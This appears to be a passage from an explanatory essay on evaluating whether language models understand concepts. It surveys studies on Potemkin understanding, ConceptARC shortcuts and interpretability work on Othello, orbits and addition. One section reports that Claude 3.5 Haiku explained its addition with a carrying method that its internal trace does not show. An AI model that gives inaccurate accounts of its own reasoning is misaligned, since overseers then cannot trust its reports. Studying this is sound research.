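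Test results can also underestimate ability. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy once someone has covered it with a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers argued that the babies do know this but forget the toy, or can't coordinate the movements needed to get at it. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a similar gap between ability and performance in small language models. The probabilities the models gave to sentences showed that the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly when asked to make that judgement explicitly.

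*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists several other papers that apply this distinction to AI. They include a 2020 paper by the psychologist Chaz Firestone on comparing machines with people, and a 2026 paper by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf on anthropocentric bias in the evaluation of language models.

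The distinction is easy to abuse, because a sceptic can dismiss any success as a trick and an enthusiast can blame any failure on an irrelevant difficulty. Either explanation needs its own evidence. Pfungst found evidence of a trick by hiding the questioner's face. Someone who blames a model's failure on an irrelevant difficulty should remove that difficulty and see whether the model then succeeds.

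### Methods from research on infants and animals

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Mitchell recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from psychologists who study infants and animals. These psychologists have long had to infer abilities from behaviour without assuming that their subjects think like human adults. She proposes six principles, and Mitchell also published an article on them in AI Magazine in 2026:

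1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt your hypothesis, and run control experiments for other strategies that would produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether success survives.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Consider whether performance and underlying competence have come apart.
6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

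Mitchell thinks AI researchers largely ignore the second principle, and illustrates it with a long dispute over a study of babies. In 2007, psychologists showed babies a puppet show in which one shape helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it back down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, which suggested they preferred helpful individuals. In 2012, a second group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push. When they moved the bounce to other scenes, the babies' choices depended on the bouncing instead of the helping. In 2015, the original study's first author published new experiments as evidence against this explanation. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

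Researchers have already applied the third principle to language models. In one kind of puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what pqrs should change to. Most people say pqrt. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 did better than people, or nearly as well, on four sets of analogies that included such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then created puzzles with made-up alphabets, which had some letters in a different order or symbols in place of letters. People solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, while the GPT models tested did substantially worse.

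In The Yale Review, Mitchell gives an arithmetic example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis (44 + 58 + 88), because the small ones still count. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did much worse on problems with an irrelevant detail like this. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the result isn't good evidence about current models.

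Errors can also reveal how a model works, as the sixth principle suggests. GPT-4 made more mistakes on tasks whose correct answer was unlikely text than on equivalent tasks whose answer was likely text. Its average score alone doesn't show this effect of its training to predict text.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers can test understanding with short exams because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about benchmarks on this observation. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as every possible definition of a haiku and every poem that might be one. An interpretation f marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Fₕ, the set of interpretations that people might have, is small because someone who thinks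 that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

A keystone is a minimal set S of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

if f is in Fₕ, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

For haikus, a request for the definition might be enough. But the rule holds only for interpretations in Fₕ. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would ever have, and then it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere:

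f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

In the opening example of a paper by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that were only façades.

If models can misunderstand in such ways, a high score on an exam written for people means less for a model than for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop AI-specific tests instead.

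To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- They classified examples, such as saying whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme.
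- They generated examples that met certain conditions, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- They edited examples, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

After defining a concept correctly, models still failed an average of 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, failing 23%, and Qwen2-VL did worst, failing 62%. In classification, the models got about 27% of the questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55. They doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, which gets half of the questions right.

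These results show that a correct definition was weak evidence that a model of that generation could use the concept. They don't show that no human would make the same mistakes, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. The researchers say their examples include mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. This is easy to believe of the rhymes, but less obvious for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum in which people ask whether they are overreacting. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a particular post commits it.

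Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer also rules out understanding, because the definition assigns each model one fixed interpretation and any error makes f differ from f*. By this standard, a poet who once miscounts a syllable doesn't understand haikus. It counts every failure of performance as a lack of competence, although a competent person can still make mistakes.

To address the objection that a definition alone is too easy a keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis for models that had also classified several examples correctly. The share of concepts that counted as understood rose only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

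Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and only 1.5% for o3-mini. These rates are half the published scores, which use the same doubling. They conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea, but this fits GPT-4o much better than o3-mini.

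A further test needed no human markers. When a model answered a standard benchmark question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and mark its answers. It also marked answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. If its answers and marking were sound, it would mark the first set right and the altered set wrong. Across nine models, about 31% of the marks differed from this pattern.

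Claude, for example, correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then made up an example in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly called the two people third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a misunderstanding and so regard their figure as a lower bound. But Claude may have understood what a cousin is and lost count of the generations, as people often do.

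### Unintended rules in ConceptARC

A model can also get the right answer by using a rule the test's designers did not intend. Beger and colleagues looked for such rules in ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks.

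Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to state the rule as well as draw the final grid. The models saw the grids as pictures in one version and as rows of digits in the other, with each digit standing for a colour (2 for red, for example). The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the example grids in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. They had similar data from people who had solved the puzzles as pictures in the earlier study.

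With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% for people. The next table shows results at the same effort when the models could also run Python code.

| Solver | Solved from text | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Solved from images | Stated the intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
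| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% (from images) | 73.0% | known only for solved tasks |

One puzzle shows a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude instead took the numbers representing the colours that occurred least often in the row and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid.

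Claude's rule worked when the second smallest number was also in the middle. For example, Claude reads a row of red, grey and cyan as 2, 5, 8. Each number occurs once, and the second smallest is 5, so the rule picks grey, the middle colour. If the first two cells are swapped, the row becomes 5, 2, 8 and red is in the middle, but the rule still picks grey. A person looking at the picture probably wouldn't come up with this rule, because red isn't smaller than grey.

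Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the intended ones, not as incorrect. A rule is a shortcut if it fails when conditions change, and the published percentages let us check this. Of the 480 text tasks, o3 stated an intended rule on about 275 and solved 96% of those. It stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples on about 137 and solved 55% of those. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. Both models therefore did much worse on the next grid when they had stated an unintended rule, as we would expect if those rules were shortcuts.

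This reasoning assumes that the models used the rules they stated. The stated rule matched the final grid in more than 90% of cases. A match is weak evidence when the answer was right, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. It is much stronger evidence that the model followed an unintended rule when that rule led to a wrong grid. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rules stayed in the same group across all three runs for only a little over half of the tasks.

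The comparison with people is less secure because the people saw pictures and so couldn't have used the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might find similar tricks if they had to work from the digits. But they reply that others had taken high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the format can't support that conclusion. The digits also don't fully explain the unintended or wrong rules. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct answers still came with such rules, although it could use Python to turn the pictures into numbers.

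The researchers also couldn't classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of them were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost as high as o3's. If they were unintended or wrong as often as the classified rules, the figure would be 9%. So people probably used the intended concepts more often than o3, but we can't tell from these data how much more often.

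On images, accuracy understated the models' ability. All three stated the intended rule more often than they solved the task, usually because they misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Accuracy also understated Claude's ability on text, because some of its errors were in formatting, which has nothing to do with abstraction. Claude scored 60.2% without Python, but would have scored 72.5%, almost the human score, if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

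All three models date from 2025, and their successors are much stronger. Beger and colleagues ran a small test of the later GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzle set that inspired ConceptARC. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves every puzzle unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to the digits during training. Rows of symbols may also be harder for a model to read, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

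### Five uses of one rule

If a model has found the intended rule, it should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined the Potemkin tests with the ARC puzzles to find out whether newer models can. For each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a model saw the usual examples and had to use the rule in five ways:

- Definition: write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
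- Classification: judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule. All five judgements must be right.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
- Inversion: start from a final grid and find a first grid that would lead to it.

Programs checked all the answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the standard way, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73% and Kimi K2.5 solved 63%. The five models managed all five uses on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their standard scores. Kimi had a lower standard score than MiniMax but managed all five uses on more of the puzzles, 39% compared with 21%. Gemini and Claude had similar standard scores, but Gemini managed all five uses on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

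Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, because models have probably trained on the public ones. On the new puzzles, no model succeeded at all five uses more than 8% of the time, and the weakest did so 1% of the time.

Some of the drop is expected because passing all five uses is harder than passing any one of them. A model that passed each use 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and at 80% this falls to 33%. Beger and colleagues made this calculation for each model from its actual scores, and every model passed all five more often than predicted, by 7 to 19 percentage points on the public puzzles. Models that succeeded at one use of a rule were therefore more likely to succeed at the others. This could be because they had grasped the rule, or just because some puzzles are easier than others in every respect.

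In a second analysis, the researchers tried to separate failure to transfer a rule from unreliability by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five uses. Testing each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappears without the generation task (15.0% against 14.4%). Much of what looks like failure to transfer a rule may therefore be failure to apply it reliably even in a single format. When tested on ten versions of the test, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

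Unreliability matters for functional equivalence because robust matching requires a low error rate. But being unreliable is a different fault from having a concept that works in one kind of question but not in another.

We also don't know how people would do on the five uses, because nobody tested them. For the new puzzles, two or three members of the research team tried only the standard task, and the team kept a puzzle if at least one of them solved it. Definition was the hardest use for every model on the new puzzles, with success rates of 6% to 25%, and most people would fail it because they can't program. A fairer test would let people state the rule in words. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, so higher settings might narrow the gap.

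Gemini passed the classification test on 19% of the new puzzles and MiniMax on 14%, but a model that rejected every pair would have passed on 16%, because most of the pairs were invalid.

Beger and colleagues claim that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. They took the cases in which a model's program correctly solved the puzzle's own examples and test grid, and compared the program with the model's answers in classification, generation and inversion. On the public puzzles, these answers agreed with the program 99.1% of the time when they were right, but only 21.1% of the time when they were wrong. On the new puzzles, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%.

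The low figures follow almost automatically from the way the comparison works. If a program is entirely correct, any wrong answer must disagree with it, so agreement after a wrong answer would be 0%, whatever the cause of the mistake. Agreement reaches 21.1% only because some programs that passed the check still go wrong on other grids. The low figure does rule out consistently following a bad program as the cause of most of the mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a mistake came from a misunderstanding, a slip or a misread grid. For that, it would be more useful to know how often a model that had written a correct program went wrong elsewhere, and what those mistakes looked like.

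The model also answered each question in a fresh conversation, so it couldn't see its earlier program and had to work out the rule again from the examples. A person who contradicts her own definition a minute later has usually forgotten it or never grasped it, but the model may have settled on a different rule the second time, which the repeated ConceptARC runs suggest is common. Researchers could test whether this explains the contradictions by showing the model its own correct program before asking the other questions.

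### One rule on ten grids

The simplest way to test whether a rule carries over is to have a model apply the same operation to more grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. A program generated the puzzles, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a wrong rule is less likely to pass by chance.

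They tested eight reasoning models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had found the right rule for some puzzles and always applied it correctly, but solved no grids on the rest, it would have solved all ten on about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten on about 1%, since 0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. The actual figure lies between these extremes. The model had a dependable method for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others.

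Its scores also varied with the concept. It solved 83% of the grids for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but only 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the counting puzzles may be hard partly because they display the count as coloured stripes laid over the original grid.

As with PotARCin, there are no human scores for comparison. The researchers checked that three examples were enough to identify each rule, and an independent annotator recognised the intended concept in nearly 97% of the puzzles. But people might also make a mistake somewhere in ten grids, especially large ones. The study used only open models, the largest with about 120 billion weights, so we can't tell from it how GPT-6.2 Astra or its rivals would do. We can't tell from their high ARC-AGI-3 scores either, because that benchmark measures how efficiently a model completes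 a game, not whether it can apply one rule without error.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network on the puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the large models. Its results aren't directly comparable with theirs, because the large models saw only three examples and had no training on the new puzzles. But they show that a network that fails to generalise from a few examples may still generalise from more. Needing more examples counts against a network's understanding if one accepts Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion that understanding should need little data.

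Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. They compared each puzzle with one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that used a different operation. In one of the later layers, the puzzle's representation was closer to that of the puzzle with the same operation in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Controlling for measured visual similarities barely changed this. When they grouped the puzzles by ConceptARC's own concepts instead, the figure was 65%. This suggests that the model represents something that different puzzles have in common, though not mainly the concepts that the test's designers chose. They haven't yet shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles, which would require changing the representations and seeing whether its answers change too.

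## What the inside of the models shows

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a network cause its behaviour and what those parts compute. It includes the question of whether Qwen3.5-27B uses the representations that Mondorf and colleagues found. Two networks can give the same answers in different ways, like the two models at the stove. On the causal-model and compression accounts, the way a network produces its answers can determine whether it understands. It also affects how we should expect the network to behave in untested cases.

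### Reading a network and changing it

Millière and Buckner use sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" to explain how researchers can test if a model keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural.

At each layer, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, x. Researchers record x for many sentences with singular or plural subjects, and then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

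score = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the products and b to get a score. A positive score means "plural" and a negative score means "singular". If the probe also gets new sentences right, x contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

The network may still not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers also erase the information about singular and plural from x, leave the rest as intact as they can, and check how well the model matches verbs to subjects. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model got worse at it.

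A model's mistakes allow a further test. Suppose it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If it does so because x represents the subject as singular, the probe should give a negative score, and shifting x towards "plural" should correct the verb. Millière and Buckner would count these results as evidence that x misrepresented the subject. This matters because many philosophers think a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it.

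### A network that tracks an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. Because one move can change many squares, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

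In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network based on GPT-2 on such lists alone. It never saw a board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. This was still true when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular move, about a quarter of all possible games, so the network couldn't have been relying only on memorised games.

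Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square. Linear probes did badly. Probes that were small neural networks made errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, but a sceptic could say that such a probe is partly working out the board itself. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes succeed if they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

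Both teams also altered the network's internal state so that, for example, a disc changed sides. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, even though the list of moves it had received was the same. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, repeat Li's comparison with a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

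This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but it doesn't show that the network has a neat way of working the board out. Lin and colleagues examined an Othello network in 2024 and found many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays on A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other units track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. Nanda and colleagues had also noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, when simpler rules may be enough.

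These findings are compatible, because the network may use the narrow rules to update its board. But the actual rules of Othello are few and treat every square alike. Someone who needed a special rule for A4 could follow a game perfectly well and still grasp its principles poorly.

### A street map and a law of gravity

Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, has collected evidence that networks can predict well without a coherent model of what they predict. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, he and his colleagues trained a network on directions for driving around Manhattan, and 99% of the directions it gave were accurate. But when they tried to draw the street map implied by its directions, it had roads that don't exist, diagonal routes across the grid and a leap over Central Park. Vafa said the network seemed to have one map of Manhattan when it turned right and a completely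 different one when it turned left.

The researchers built this map from the network's output, so it is only indirect evidence of what is inside the network. Still, if the directions came from a single consistent map, they should fit together into one. A driver who followed them would usually arrive, but would probably have trouble at a closed road, where getting around requires knowing how the remaining streets connect.

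Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, went on to study how networks learn something new. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the rest somehow, and the way it does so reveals what it treats as important. For Othello, the test went like this:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
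3. Have the network label other sequences. If it goes by the board, it should give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same board.
4. Repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels.

Vafa and colleagues used one score to measure whether a network treated move sequences that led to the same Othello board alike, and another to measure whether it distinguished sequences that led to different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the other kinds of network they tested, training on Othello raised one score and lowered the other.

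The untrained transformer's fairly high scores make the result hard to interpret. It can't have known the rules, so scoring that well evidently doesn't require knowing them. Vafa and colleagues chose sequences with the same moves in different orders, to prevent a network from telling boards apart just by which moves had occurred.

In another, clearer experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network that could already predict moves to reconstruct the whole board. When it got the board wrong, its version often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. In those cases, the network had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who tested whether the internal board guides the next move, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network draws on the board when it learns a different task.

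Their best-known experiment concerns gravity. They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is the maximum.) They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

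F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others badly. The researchers also trained it on forces in thousands of simulated solar systems, and then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

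*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token was represented by a random list of numbers at the start of training, so the network had no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network, they could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A network can't calculate a force that depends on distances if it doesn't represent those distances accurately.

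Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on a simpler version of the problem. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

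With a hundred positions, the network apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it represented the force, as Newton would have. A standard approximation for short time steps helps to explain why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given two positions has enough information to compute the first two terms. To predict accurately, it must also compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given a hundred positions can predict accurately without doing this.

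The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. This weakens the case that better prediction alone leads to causal models. If understanding were compression, the ellipse-fitting network would do well, because an ellipse describes an orbit compactly and accurately, but an ellipse leaves out what keeps the planet in its orbit.

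Liu and colleagues make a good case that using a transformer did not make the original failure inevitable, but their second network is only partly Newtonian. The central body had the same mass in all their simulations, so the network could not learn what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. They also relied on probes and didn't change the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit would change with it. None of the networks in these experiments was a language model trained on ordinary text, and one whose training text included physics textbooks may represent gravity quite differently.

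### How networks add

Researchers have found it easier to work out how models do addition than how they handle gravity. In 2023, Nanda and another group of colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The researchers kept back some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums for testing. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

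Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had found. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network uses five circles. On each one, a step from one number to the next turns through k/113 of a full circle, with a different whole number k for each. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score:

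score(c) = sum over the five circles of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The right answer scores 1 on every circle, because cos 0 = 1. A single circle wouldn't be enough to pick it out, because some wrong answers score almost as high. When k is 1, an answer that is too high by one scores 0.998. When k is 50, the same answer scores −0.94, but one that is too high by nine scores 0.99. The answer that is too high by nine scores only 0.88 when k is 1. The right answer therefore comes out ahead when the scores from all the circles are added up.

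The researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training and found that the circles had formed before accuracy on the new sums jumped. The jump came while the network was losing its memorised answers. They had penalised large weights during training, which favours compact methods, and the jump didn't occur without this penalty. The network ended up with a general method for these sums, though not one that children are taught.

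Large language models also combine several partial calculations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one path puts the sum at roughly 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. A further mechanism works on the last two digits together. The model works much like the estimating machine imagined earlier, except that all its paths run at the same time and each contributes to the final answer.

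When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it gave the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their trace shows no such procedure. Carrying means passing a 1 from the ones to the tens, and in the trace the rough estimate makes that step unnecessary, though Beckmann and Queloz see a resemblance between carrying and the last-digit mechanisms.

The model learned from people's writing how they explain addition, and it learned to add because that lowered its loss. Training didn't require the explanation to match the method, so the mismatch need not be an attempt to mislead anyone. Millière and Buckner describe a similar gap in reasoning models, whose written steps can be invalid even when the final answer is right. A correct explanation of carrying is therefore good evidence that the model has learned how people carry, but it provides little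 evidence of how the model added 36 and 59.

In 2025, two other groups published apparently opposite accounts of how language models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, found that models represent numbers along a spiral, which records both a number's size and its place in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, found many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a sum within a certain range, and described them together as a "bag of heuristics".

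The accounts are closer than the titles suggest. A number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, and this corresponds to a position on a circle with ten steps:

angle = 2π × number / 10

A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 therefore responds to one position on the circle. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether so many overlapping pieces should be called a single method.

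Heuristics can combine to form an algorithm. The path for the last digit can't distinguish 95 from 85, and the path for the size can't distinguish 95 from 94, but together they pick out the right answer, even for pairs of numbers the model has never seen. As with the estimating machine, the combination isn't a shortcut, though a test for robust matching should include long numbers.

### The same picture from two kinds of network

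In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs are almost identical. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of each point and returning the colour there. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others with the standard method to draw the same pictures, one of which was a skull.

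Each unit inside such a network also produces a value for every point, so the researchers could display its output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the units' pictures built up the skull in an orderly way, and changing a single weight could open or close its mouth. In the conventionally trained network, the pictures were a jumble, and similar changes distorted the skull without altering any single recognisable part. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that large models have it too.

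Their suspicion goes well beyond the experiment. The networks were tiny, and the conventionally trained ones had only to reproduce one picture, so nothing in their training favoured a mouth that could move. A language model is trained on millions of sentences involving mouths. But the comparison does show that a perfect output doesn't determine how a network is organised internally, and that this organisation matters when someone wants to change the output sensibly.

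### Compression and detail

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how people and language models organise concepts. People count both robins and penguins as birds, but they regard a robin as a more typical bird. Psychologists measured many such judgements in the 1970s, and Shani and colleagues compared the results with the distances between words inside a range of models. They scored each way of grouping the words by

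L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity measures how much information it takes to specify each item's group. Distortion measures how much the items within a group differ, and β sets how heavily those differences count. Putting all animals into a single group would keep complexity low but lose a lot of detail, while giving every animal its own group would preserve the detail but increase complexity.

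The models' groups resembled human categories far more than chance would predict. Within the groups, the models only weakly matched people's judgements of how typical each item was. The models also had lower values of L, which makes them more efficient than people by this measure. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep details that may be useful in other situations.

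This is a problem for the view that understanding is just compression, because that view would imply that the models understand birds better than the people in the psychologists' studies. A defender could reply that L leaves out what people use their concepts for. The comparison also relied largely on the lists of numbers that models assign to single words, before attention has added any context, so it provides little evidence about whether a model distinguishes penguins from robins in a story.

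### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz have tried to fit findings like these into a theory. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

| Tier | What the model needs | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A single internal feature that connects many descriptions of the same thing | The feature responds to the thing in many forms and most strongly to that thing alone, and changing it changes the output | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
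| State of the world | Connections between features that match the facts, and in some cases keep up with changes | Researchers can read the facts from the network, and altering them alters the answers that depend on them | The Othello board |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that connects a whole class of facts | Researchers can identify the steps, which work for new cases, and disabling them removes the ability | Addition modulo 113 |

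A feature here is usually a direction in the space of the network's activity, and the feature gets stronger as the activity moves along that direction. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. The feature responded only weakly to similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

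That intervention shows that the feature affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the feature normally functions as a concept, since the model would never activate the feature that strongly by itself. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model can still answer questions about the bridge, and whether it answers questions about other bridges as well as before.

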